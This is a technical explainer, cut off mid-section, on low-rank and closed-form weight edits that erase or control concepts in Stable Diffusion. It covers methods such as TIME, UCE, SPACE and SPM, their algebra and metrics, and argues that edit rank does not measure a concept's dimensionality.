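# What low-rank weight edits show about the dimensionality of concepts in diffusion models

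## Low-rank edits and the question of how many dimensions a concept has

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Its output depends on its weights, which are large matrices of numbers learned in training, and an engineer can change a trained model by adding another matrix to some of them. Such edits can stop a model from drawing Mickey Mouse, a living person's face or the style of Van Gogh. They can also let the user control an attribute with a number, so that raising it makes the people in the pictures look older. In the research literature, a concept is anything that a user can ask for in a prompt and the model can draw, such as an object, a person, a style, an attribute or a category like nudity.

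Many of the added matrices have very low rank. Some have rank one, which means they respond to only one direction of the vectors passing through them. Some researchers take this as a sign that the concept itself occupies only one or a few directions inside the model. The idea is attractive because the lowest rank at which an edit works would then measure how many dimensions the concept has. Most of the evidence on rank comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022, so that model is the natural worked example.

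### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of an image, which is then expanded into pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and expand the grid back into an image. They then ran the whole generating process on the small grid, which they call the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, according to *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023). The latent therefore has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 in the image.

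*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes how these models generate a picture from noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and a random number generator fills the latent with noise. The main network is a U-Net, so named because it shrinks the grid through several resolutions and then enlarges it again. It takes the noisy latent and the prompt's vectors and predicts the noise. The program removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the cleaner latent back into the U-Net for another round. After perhaps fifty rounds, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into a picture.

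In each round the U-Net actually makes two predictions, one with the prompt's vectors c and one with those of an empty prompt ∅. The program combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which pushes the picture further towards the prompt than the prompted prediction would on its own. It also multiplies any change in the prompted prediction by α, including one caused by a weight edit.

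The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, one per token position. Each of these vectors, called text embeddings, depends on the tokens around it, so "roses" has a different embedding in "a pack of blue roses" than in "a pack of roses". In the paper that introduced MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. So a concept may be spread across several vectors even before it reaches the image network.

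The embeddings enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each such layer has a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, which turn every text embedding into a key and a value. A query matrix W_Q does the same kind of job for the image, turning the features at each position of the latent grid into a query. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV,$$

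where m is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of image position and token. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to one, and the output there is the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a token has influence, and the values determine what it contributes.

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, chose to edit the key and value matrices because both act only on the text, regardless of the state of the image or the denoising step. A single edit therefore applies to every image the model generates from that text. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE, 2023) changes the same two matrices, as do newer methods that compute an edit directly from a formula, such as the one in *Empty SPACE* (2026). *Concept Removal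 for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also describes this family of edits as an update to W_K and W_V in chosen layers.

Newer image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer and lack its cross-attention modules, so in *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) apply the corresponding edits to the first layers that process the text. They also point out that most erasure methods were developed on the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion and may not transfer cleanly to newer models. Counts of layers and matrices for Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore describe only that design.

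### Rank, LoRA and the size of an edit

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on. It equals the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the matrix. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\4&0&-2\\6&0&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one. It maps a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃) to the column (1, 2, 3) multiplied by 2x₁ − x₃. Every output therefore lies on one line, and every input with x₃ = 2x₁, such as (1, 5, 2), gives zero. Adding a second product, the column (0, 1, 0) times the row (0, 1, 1), changes the middle row to (4, 1, −1) and raises the rank to two, so the outputs fill a plane.

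A weight update, ΔW, is the matrix that an edit adds to a layer's original weights W. If ΔW has rank one, it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. The edit then shifts the layer's output along the column, by an amount proportional to the input's component along the row. The output stays exactly the same only for inputs at right angles to the row, and it changes very little for inputs nearly at right angles to it. This property appeals to anyone who wants to remove one thing from a model and leave the rest alone.

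The usual way to train such an update is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for large language models. They freeze the original matrix W₀, of size d by k, and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA,$$

with B of size d by r and A of size r by k. Training adjusts only B and A. Since B starts at zero, the model begins unchanged, and afterwards one can add BA into W₀ so that the edited model runs as fast as the original. The chosen number r is a ceiling. Training can leave ΔW with a lower rank than r, never a higher one.

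Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers. *P+* (2023) lists five at each of the grid resolutions 64, 32 and 16, and one at resolution 8. The configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for version 1.2, which has the same layout, gives widths of 320, 640, 1280 and 1280 for those four resolutions, and 768 for the text. So five layers have output width 320, five have 640 and six have 1280. A full key or value matrix holds 768 numbers for each unit of output width, while a rank-one update needs only one column as long as the output width and one row of 768 numbers.

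| Output width | Layers | Key and value matrices | Numbers in the full matrices | Numbers in a rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 10 | 2,457,600 | 10,880 |
| 640 | 5 | 10 | 4,915,200 | 14,080 |
| 1280 | 6 | 12 | 11,796,480 | 24,576 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 19,169,280 | 49,536 |

The total is consistent with published figures. Orgad and colleagues report that the key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. The U-Net of the near-identical version 1.5 has 860 million parameters, according to *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025), and 2.2% of that is about 19 million. A rank-one update of all 32 matrices has nearly 400 times fewer parameters than the matrices themselves, and a rank-r update has r times as many parameters as a rank-one update.

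The expectation that so few numbers would be enough came from work on language models. Li and colleagues and Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that large networks have a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that they can learn a task well even when training is confined to a small random subspace of all the weights. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the update to each weight matrix would have a low "intrinsic rank". Low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee low rank, though. For example, if training adjusts only a single number that multiplies a fixed random matrix, the update has one free parameter but full rank.

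Their tests on GPT-3 supported the guess. When they adapted the query and value matrices to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank one and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not claim that a small rank would always be enough. In a footnote, they say that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small rank if the task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining. Lu and colleagues later used the idea as a premise in concept erasure. Citing LoRA, they justify their adapters on the grounds that weight changes for specific tasks usually have low intrinsic rank.

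### What counts as a successful edit

The claim that a rank-one edit suffices means little without a standard for success. Lu and colleagues require that prompts naming the target concept no longer produce it (efficacy), that the same hold for synonyms and other wordings (generality), and that everything else stay as it was (specificity). Orgad and colleagues had already used these terms, which they took from work on editing language models.

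The most direct measure is classifier accuracy. Lu and colleagues erased ten everyday categories, such as airplane and cat, from ten separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With each copy they generated 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of the" plus the erased name, 200 for each of three synonyms, and 200 for each of the nine other categories. CLIP then served as the classifier. Low accuracy is good on the target (Acc_e) and its synonyms (Acc_g), and high accuracy is good on the other nine (Acc_s). They combine the three in a harmonic mean:

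$$H = \frac{3}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1} + (\mathrm{Acc}_s)^{-1} + (1-\mathrm{Acc}_g)^{-1}}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its terms is low, which matters here because an edit that does nothing has perfect specificity. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, an older method called Concept Ablation left the other nine categories recognizable 98.56% of the time, but it also left the target recognizable 98.34% of the time, so its combined score was 3.63 out of 100. The same approach works for faces and nudity, with specialized detectors in place of CLIP. Specificity is measured only on the concepts chosen for testing, so collateral damage, meaning unwanted change in pictures of anything other than the target, can go undetected.

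CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text. It should be low for the erased concept and high for the rest. Researchers report the score on different scales, probably because its original definition multiplies the similarity by 2.5 and some leave that factor out. Lu and colleagues report 31.34 for the unedited model on ordinary captions, while Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, report 71.94 for the unedited model's pictures of Mickey Mouse.

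The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ. A recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features across the two sets. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Most erasure papers compute it between generated images and the photographs in MS-COCO, a standard captioned dataset, to check that the edit hasn't reduced general image quality. Lyu and colleagues also compute it for individual retained concepts, such as Snoopy, to measure how far the edited model's images have drifted from the unedited model's.

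Small differences in FID mean little. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MS-COCO, Orgad and colleagues report 12.67, Lyu and colleagues 13.24 and Lu and colleagues 14.04, so a one-point gap between papers may be due entirely to the setup. FID can also fail to match human preferences. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) trains low-rank sliders that control attributes, including one for general realism. Human raters preferred that slider's pictures in about 80% of pairs, but moving it the other way, towards distortion, improved FID. Ziv and Sharif now prefer HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences, as their main measure of quality.

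LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two individual images by the features a neural network extracts from them. It is well suited to measuring how much an edit changes a picture when the original and edited models start from the same noise. For an attribute dial that should age a person without changing the background, the desired result is a low LPIPS together with a clear rise in CLIP score for the new attribute. LPIPS does not distinguish wanted from unwanted change, so it is not very informative on its own.

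### From a small edit to a small concept

If an edit of rank r is enough to erase or control a concept, one might infer that the concept has r dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues come closest to stating this inference in print when they write that "low-rank training identifies the minimal concept subspace". Lyu and colleagues make a claim only about their erasing task, for which they conclude that a one-dimensional adapter is sufficient.

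Even if an edit's rank can reveal how many dimensions a concept has, one successful edit isn't enough to establish the number. A successful rank-four edit could show only that the concept has at most four dimensions. To conclude that it has exactly four, researchers would also have to show that a rank-three edit fails with the same training and measures. That requires a rank sweep, which repeats one edit at several ranks. A rank-one edit needs no test at a lower rank, since the only matrix of lower rank is zero.

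The larger difficulty is that "dimension" can refer to three different quantities. The one of interest here is concept dimensionality, the number of independent directions in the model's internal space needed to represent the concept. It is a property of embeddings and activations, the vectors that pass through the network as it runs. Dogs might need many directions, since pictures of them differ in breed, pose, lighting and much else, but evidence for or against this would have to come from the vectors.

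The rank of an update to a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions the update responds to, which need not match the number of directions the concept takes up deeper in the network. Suppose the U-Net has a many-dimensional way of rendering dogs, all of which depends on the embedding of the word "dog". A rank-one update can cancel a layer's response to that embedding. The model would then stop drawing dogs even though the machinery for drawing them was intact, and the rank would reflect how the word triggers the concept rather than how many dimensions the concept has. The rank can also be higher than necessary. Training has no built-in preference for the lowest-rank update, so a rank-eight edit may do what a rank-one edit could.

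Describing an edit as "rank one" tends to obscure its total size across layers. All 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receive the same text embeddings. If each matrix gets its own rank-one update, each can respond to a different direction of the text. Stacked together, the 32 updates form a matrix with 24,960 rows and 768 columns, whose rank can be as high as 32. The edit can therefore depend on up to 32 separate directions in the text, and it acts again at every denoising step.

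An edit's total size depends on how many matrices it changes as well as on its rank. In the GPT-3 experiments, a rank-one update of the query and value matrices in all 96 layers has about 4.7 million trainable numbers, and it reached the 73.4% mentioned above. A rank-64 update of the query matrices alone has about 151 million, and it reached 70.0%. Spreading the edit over more matrices helped more than raising the rank in one type. Size and rank also differ in image models. Lyu and colleagues insert their one-dimensional adapter into many layers and put its size at 0.0005 times that of the model. For a model with 860 million parameters, that is about 430,000 numbers, more than eight times the 49,536 in a rank-one update of every key and value matrix.

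## Closed-form edits, whose rank is set in advance

A closed-form edit is a weight update computed from a formula, without training. The researcher chooses what the edited matrix should output for certain text embeddings, then solves a least-squares problem to get the new weights. These edits make it easiest to see what rank means, because the formula shows the rank directly.

### From TIME to Unified Concept Editing

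Orgad and colleagues built TIME, the forerunner of these methods, to change a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red. The user supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token of the first prompt with the same token in the second and ignores the extra word "blue". The embedding of "roses" in the second prompt still encodes the colour.

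Let cᵢ be the embedding of a token in the first prompt, cᵢ* the embedding of its partner in the second, and W₀ one of the model's original key or value matrices. TIME replaces W₀ with the matrix W that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2 .$$

The sum is small when "roses" gives nearly the same output after the edit as it gave in the blue prompt before it. The last term adds up the squared changes to all the matrix entries, weighted by λ, so a small λ allows a strong edit.

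Orgad and colleagues tried 104 such edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. The edited prompt produced the new version in 88.1% of images, up from 10.5%. The edits also affected related concepts that should have stayed the same. For instance, an edit that turns dogs green should leave cats their usual colour. Prompts of this kind gave the right result 68.3% of the time, down from 90.1%. Edits to one profession also affected others. An edit that made the model draw more female software developers also made it draw more female CEOs. The λ term penalizes changes in every direction equally, so it gives no extra protection to related concepts.

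Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the user name what should stay the same. The user writes a list E of embeddings to edit, each with a desired output vᵢ*, and a list P of embeddings to retain. UCE then minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert^2 .$$

To erase a concept, the user sets vᵢ* to the original output for some replacement, so vᵢ* = W₀cᵢ*. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* replaces an artist's name with a word like "art", and "nudity" with the empty prompt.

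The objective is a sum of squares, so it has its minimum where its derivative with respect to W is zero. Dividing that derivative by two gives

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}(Wc_j-W_0c_j)c_j^\top=0 .$$

Moving everything that contains W to the left gives

$$WN=\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top,\qquad N=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top ,$$

and multiplying both sides by N⁻¹ on the right gives the new weights:

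$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)N^{-1}.$$

The last step requires N to be invertible. N is a 768 × 768 matrix, and each product ccᵀ adds at most one to its rank, so the two lists together must contain 768 linearly independent vectors. Because most lists are far shorter, UCE adds 768 artificial retained vectors, one along each coordinate axis. If these are the only retained vectors and are scaled so that their products sum to λ times the identity matrix, the solution is the same as TIME's. MACE relies on the same algebra.

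### The list of embeddings sets the rank

The rank is easier to see in the weight update, ΔW = W − W₀. Since W₀ = W₀NN⁻¹, one can subtract W₀N inside the brackets. The retained terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-W_0c_i)\,c_i^\top N^{-1}.$$

Each term is a column, vᵢ* − W₀cᵢ, times a row, cᵢᵀN⁻¹, so the rank of the update is at most the number of embeddings in the edit list. It can be lower, for example if two embeddings are multiples of each other, or if an embedding already gives the desired output, so its column is zero.

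The retained concepts appear only in N. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank, so neither the retained concepts nor λ affects the rank of the update, though both affect how well the edit works. When Orgad and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 100,000 on a validation set of eight edits, success on related prompts fell from 67.8% to 33.1%, and the share of neighbouring prompts that stayed correct rose from 65.4% to 74.5%.

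Retained concepts can also reduce interference without adding anything to the edit list. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* measures how far the images for 35 professions are from an equal gender split. The average was 0.67 for the unedited model, 0.44 after TIME, and 0.31 after TIME with retained concepts.

The choice of embeddings, on the other hand, directly changes the limit on the rank. TIME edits every token of the source prompt and, in its standard form, of three rephrasings that begin "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". For "a dog", the rephrasings increase the number of edited words from two to seventeen, which raises the highest possible rank even though the concept is the same. The best harmonic mean of success on related prompts and correctness on neighbouring ones was 66.3% without the rephrasings and 66.6% with them.

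UCE uses only the last token of a concept's name, so each name contributes one embedding and erasing it takes a rank-one update, whether the name is "golf ball", "nudity" or "Van Gogh". UCE can erase 100 artists at once before image quality suffers, using an update of rank at most 100. The rank depends on how many names the user lists, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept has.

### What the two sides of the product measure

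With a single edited embedding c, the update is

$$\Delta W=(v^*-W_0c)\,(c^\top N^{-1}).$$

The row on the right multiplies a text embedding x to give the number cᵀN⁻¹x, which determines how strongly the edit acts. The column on the left is the resulting change in output. Neither describes the range of images of the concept that the model can generate.

One can make this argument more exact for erasure. Because v* = W₀c*, the original matrix factors out:

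$$W=W_0\big(I+(c^*-c)\,c^\top N^{-1}\big).$$

*Empty SPACE* also writes UCE's solution with W₀ factored out on the left. Everything inside the brackets depends only on text embeddings, so it is the same for all 32 key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edited model therefore behaves exactly like the original model with each text embedding x changed to

$$x+(c^*-c)\,(c^\top N^{-1}x).$$

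An engineer could leave every weight alone, apply this change to the output of the text encoder, and get the same pictures.

So UCE erases a concept by changing the text signal that reaches the image network, without using any information about how the network draws the concept. As Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), UCE needs no sample images and no backpropagation through the generator. The updates to all 32 matrices share the same row vector, so they have rank one when stacked together, whereas separately trained rank-one updates can reach rank 32.

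To make pictures of doctors racially diverse, UCE's method for reducing bias sets the desired output to W₀(c + α₁a₁ + … + α₅a₅), where a₁ to a₅ are the embeddings of five racial categories and the α's control their strength. Because the five attributes are summed into a single column, the update for "doctor" in one pass of the formula still has rank one, even though the intended change in the pictures involves five attributes.

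Other closed-form methods reach different ranks for the same task. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The difference between the new and old weights need not have low rank, even for one target. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) works on the value vectors, which are the outputs of the value matrices. It multiplies the target's value vector t by the inverse of a matrix Σ built from the value vectors of retained concepts. Much like cᵀN⁻¹ in UCE, the resulting vector Σ⁻¹t reduces the contribution of whatever the target has in common with the retained concepts. This method changes no weights, so its weight update has rank zero. The rank of an update therefore doesn't measure the concept's dimensionality, since erasing the same concept takes an update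 of rank one under UCE, possibly hundreds under the orthogonal method, and zero under the value-vector method.

An experiment with UCE can show whether the edit works. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports erasing ten object classes separately, with no retained concepts beyond the artificial ones. On average, a classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. So for most of these objects, redirecting one text embedding is enough to stop the model from drawing the object when a prompt names it, which is a finding about the text embeddings.

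### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows how the retained list changes the trigger. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that the output is simply the input. The target is c = (1, 0), and the edit should send it to zero. The only retained vector is p = (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with c. The two vectors already span the plane, so N has an inverse without any artificial vectors:

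$$N=cc^\top+pp^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad N^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trigger cᵀN⁻¹ is the top row of the inverse, (1, −0.75). The column is v* − W₀c = (−1, 0). Their product is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix acts exactly as intended on both listed vectors. It sends c to (0, 0), and it leaves p unchanged because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

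The edit moves the vector (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), even though that vector is on neither list and is orthogonal to c. The trigger had to tilt away from c to give no response to p, and the tilted trigger responds to (0, 1). If the user had not listed p, and had used only a tiny λ to make N invertible, the trigger would have pointed along c. Then (0, 1) would not have moved, and p would have moved to about (0, 0.8), a shift of 0.6. Protecting p therefore caused a shift of 0.75 in (0, 1).

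The side effect grows as the retained vector approaches the target. With p = (0.96, 0.28), which is close to c, the trigger becomes (1, −3.43), and the edit maps (0, 1) to (3.43, 1). This matters because the concepts people most want to protect are often close to the target.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since a rank-one update of a real key or value matrix depends on only one direction in the 768-dimensional input. Protecting the listed concepts may also protect unlisted ones that resemble them. In one test of UCE, the researchers erased ten artists, retained varying numbers of others and measured the effect on artists who were on neither list. When they retained 500 or more, the unlisted artists were almost unaffected. An unlisted artist's embedding is probably close to a combination of many listed artists' embeddings, whereas (0, 1) is not a multiple of p.

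Still, a guarantee for listed embeddings covers only those embeddings and their combinations. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) points out this limit for SPEED, a later closed-form method that confines its updates to directions in which the retained embeddings have almost no component. Listing a word such as "church" doesn't fully protect it either. Zhang and colleagues observe that the word may have a different embedding in a user's prompt, depending on its position and the words around it.

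### Damage to concepts on the retained list

In the example, the retained vector came through untouched. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is not always so for a UCE update with a single target. Suppose that some retained vector p satisfies

$$c^\top N^{-1}p\;\ge\;\mu\;c^\top N^{-1}c\qquad\text{for some }\mu>0 .$$

Then

$$\lVert\Delta W\,p\rVert\;\ge\;\mu\,\lVert\Delta W\,c\rVert .$$

If p activates the trigger at least μ times as strongly as the target does, the edit changes p's output at least μ times as much as it changes the target's.

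The edit moves the output for p by (v* − W₀c) times cᵀN⁻¹p and the output for c by the same vector times cᵀN⁻¹c, so the change for p is (cᵀN⁻¹p)/(cᵀN⁻¹c) times the change for c. If the edit redirects "golf ball" to "sphere", a retained concept that activates the trigger also shifts towards "sphere".

When TIME edits a single embedding c, the trigger is parallel to c, so any other embedding activates it in proportion to its inner product with c. This could explain why editing the concept "software developer" also changed "CEO". UCE tilts the trigger away from the retained concepts, but usually not far enough to make it orthogonal to them. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a regression line, which minimizes the total error without passing through every point.

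In the two-dimensional example, cᵀN⁻¹p is zero, so the theorem's condition fails and p does not change. The same happens whenever c is not a combination of the retained vectors, because then some matrix meets every requirement on both lists exactly. But UCE's artificial vectors point along all the coordinate axes, and every c is a combination of those, so no matrix can meet every requirement. If the example includes artificial vectors with a total weight of λ = 0.1, the target shrinks to 0.13 of its length instead of vanishing, p moves by 0.07, about 8% as much as the target, and (0, 1) still moves by 0.56.

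The theorem concerns the trade-off between the terms of UCE's objective, and does not show that rank-one edits must damage similar concepts. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, which requires ΔW to map every retained embedding to exactly zero, also gives a rank-one update for a single target. In the two-dimensional example, it gives the same matrix as UCE. A rank-one edit can therefore leave a retained vector unchanged and move an unlisted one a long way.

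### The "golf ball" case

If the rank of a UCE edit depends on which tokens go on the list, a poor choice could make a concept look harder to erase than it is. Zhang and colleagues found a possible case when they tested UCE on the ten objects from its original evaluation, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares their results with the original ones for the seven objects with two-word names, giving the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object before and after the edit.

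| Object | Original UCE test: before | After | Zhang and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Chain saw | 66.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 14.8 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| English springer | 92.5 | 0.2 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 0.8 | 99.0 | 56.0 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

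An appendix to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* attributes the poor results on golf balls and cassette players to the last-token rule. It argues that the first word carries most of the meaning in these names. Redirecting "ball" to "sphere" leaves the model with something like "golf sphere", which it still draws as a golf ball.

Zhang and colleagues then edited all the tokens of the name. They report that accuracy on "golf ball" fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, and that the drop in accuracy on other concepts shrank from 20.8 to 16.2 points. These numbers almost certainly describe "cassette player" instead. The starting figures, 12.0% and 20.8 points, match the cassette player results in their main table, where the golf ball results are 56.0% and 6.2 points. The 3.3 points they quote for their own method in the same comparison is also the cassette player figure.

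Either way, the improvement has two possible causes. Editing both words raises the maximum rank from one to at least two, and it also adds the word that matters more. Editing "cassette" alone would separate these explanations, since it would change the more important word with a rank-one edit.

The other results suggest that the choice of embeddings matters more than the rank. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a rank-one edit of the last token brought five of the seven two-word names down to 6% or less. This is plausible even for names like "French horn", because the embedding of "horn" already carries some information from "French". In the original UCE test, the same recipe brought golf balls down to 0.8%. The two tests may have differed in the replacement word or the retained list, and "sphere" is an unusually close substitute for a golf ball. But if both tests followed the published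 last-token rule, a rank-one edit erased golf balls almost completely in the original test and clearly failed to do so in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

The last-token rule can't explain every failure either. When Zhang and colleagues applied UCE to the embedding layers of FLUX, 76% of golf balls and 63% of churches remained recognizable. "Church" is a single word, so neglect of the first word can't have caused that failure.

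Editing more tokens raised the rank of the edit, yet did less damage to other concepts. One object is not much evidence, but this result is a reason not to treat rank as a measure of how much an edit disturbs the model.

### Sparse edits

An edit can also be small by having few nonzero entries, a property called sparsity. Sparsity and rank are independent. The 768 by 768 identity matrix has only 768 nonzero entries out of 589,824, yet it has full rank. The product of a column and a row that both contain no zeros has rank one and no zero entries.

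*Empty SPACE* introduces SPACE, a sparse version of UCE. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of W's entries to UCE's objective, which already penalises changes to the weights. The new objective cannot be minimised in one step, so SPACE repeats two operations. It moves W a little in the direction that lowers UCE's objective, then pulls every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, so that entries smaller than that amount become exactly zero. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes on one graphics card.

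The paper tests the method mainly on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model with 340 million weights in its key and value matrices. After the edit, 80% to 90% of those weights are zero. When the edit removes Van Gogh's style, the edited weights take up 188 megabytes instead of 630.

SPACE makes W sparse, though, not ΔW. Setting a weight of 0.03 to zero changes it by −0.03. Since the edit sets most of the weights to zero, it changes most of them, and nothing in the method keeps the rank of ΔW low. A large edit can therefore produce a small file of weights. The method reduces the number of nonzero weights, although the paper describes it as "concentrating the concept mapping to a lower-dimensional subspace".

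SPACE erases more than UCE on this model. After SPACE's edit against Van Gogh, CLIP still recognized the style in 72% of pictures, compared with 86% for UCE and 100% for the unedited model. But SPACE also did much more damage to some other artists' styles. Recognition fell from 100% to 58% for Picasso and from 98% to 74% for Warhol, while UCE left them at 98% and 96%. Erasure was not effective when the researchers ran the same number of rounds without the sparsity penalty, so the penalty makes the difference. The results for Picasso and Warhol suggest that part of the penalty's effect is a general loss of painting styles.

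The same trade-off appears with nudity on Juggernaut-XL, a variant of Stable Diffusion XL. The unedited model produced 78 images containing nudity on a standard set of prompts, and UCE reduced that to 55. SPACE left 48 at the weakest penalty and 19 at the strongest. As the penalty increased, the kernel inception distance, a metric similar to FID, rose from 0.004 to 0.011 on prompts unrelated to nudity.

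## Adapters of rank one that erase a concept

The embeddings on the user's list determine the rank of a closed-form edit, whereas the researcher chooses the rank of a trained edit before training. SPM and MACE, two methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4, use a trained update of rank one in every layer they change, so training only has to find one column and one row per layer. Both methods still suppress objects or characters, painting styles and nudity.

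### SPM's adapter and its training

SPM is short for concept-semipermeable membrane, because the adapter should stop one concept and let the rest through. A layer with weights W normally turns an input x into Wx. Lyu and colleagues add one term:

$$y = Wx + (v_{\mathrm{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\mathrm{sig}}.$$

This is a rank-one update, with v_sig as the column and v_reg as the row.

UCE's update for a single name has the same form, but UCE computes its row from text embeddings, while SPM learns both vectors separately for each layer. SPM adds its adapters to the U-Net's linear and convolution layers, many of which take image features as input. In those layers, v_reg responds to features of the partly denoised image rather than to a word.

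Training starts with v_sig at zero, so the model behaves as before. Let ε be the original model's noise prediction, ε_M the prediction with the adapters in place, c the prompt that names the target, and s a substitute prompt. The erasing loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{era}}=\big\lVert \epsilon_M(c)-\big[\epsilon(s)-\eta\,(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(s))\big]\big\rVert^2,$$

averaged over noisy latents and denoising steps. The expression in square brackets is the goal. It starts from the prediction for the substitute and moves away from the target by an amount that η controls. By default, s is the empty prompt and η is 1. If training reaches this goal exactly and leaves the empty-prompt prediction alone, classifier-free guidance gives

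$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)-\alpha\,\big(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big).$$

The program then pushes the picture away from the target as strongly as it used to push towards it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an older method that retrains whole weight matrices, is a useful comparison because it trains the model to make the same prediction.

The erasing loss does nothing to protect other concepts, so SPM adds an anchoring loss, which penalizes any change in the model's predictions for other text encodings drawn at random. The probability of drawing an encoding a is proportional to 1 − |cos(a, c)|, where c is the target's encoding. An encoding with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target is therefore a quarter as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.2, and concepts close to the target get the least protection. Lyu and colleagues intend this for synonyms, which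 should change along with the target. But it also leaves closely related concepts with little protection, and the paper lists Minnie Mouse as a failure case when the target is Mickey.

When the model generates a picture, a gate multiplies the adapter's term by a number γ that depends on the prompt p:

$$\gamma(p)=\max\!\left(s_f(p),\ \frac{|T(c)\cap T(p)|}{|T(c)|}\right).$$

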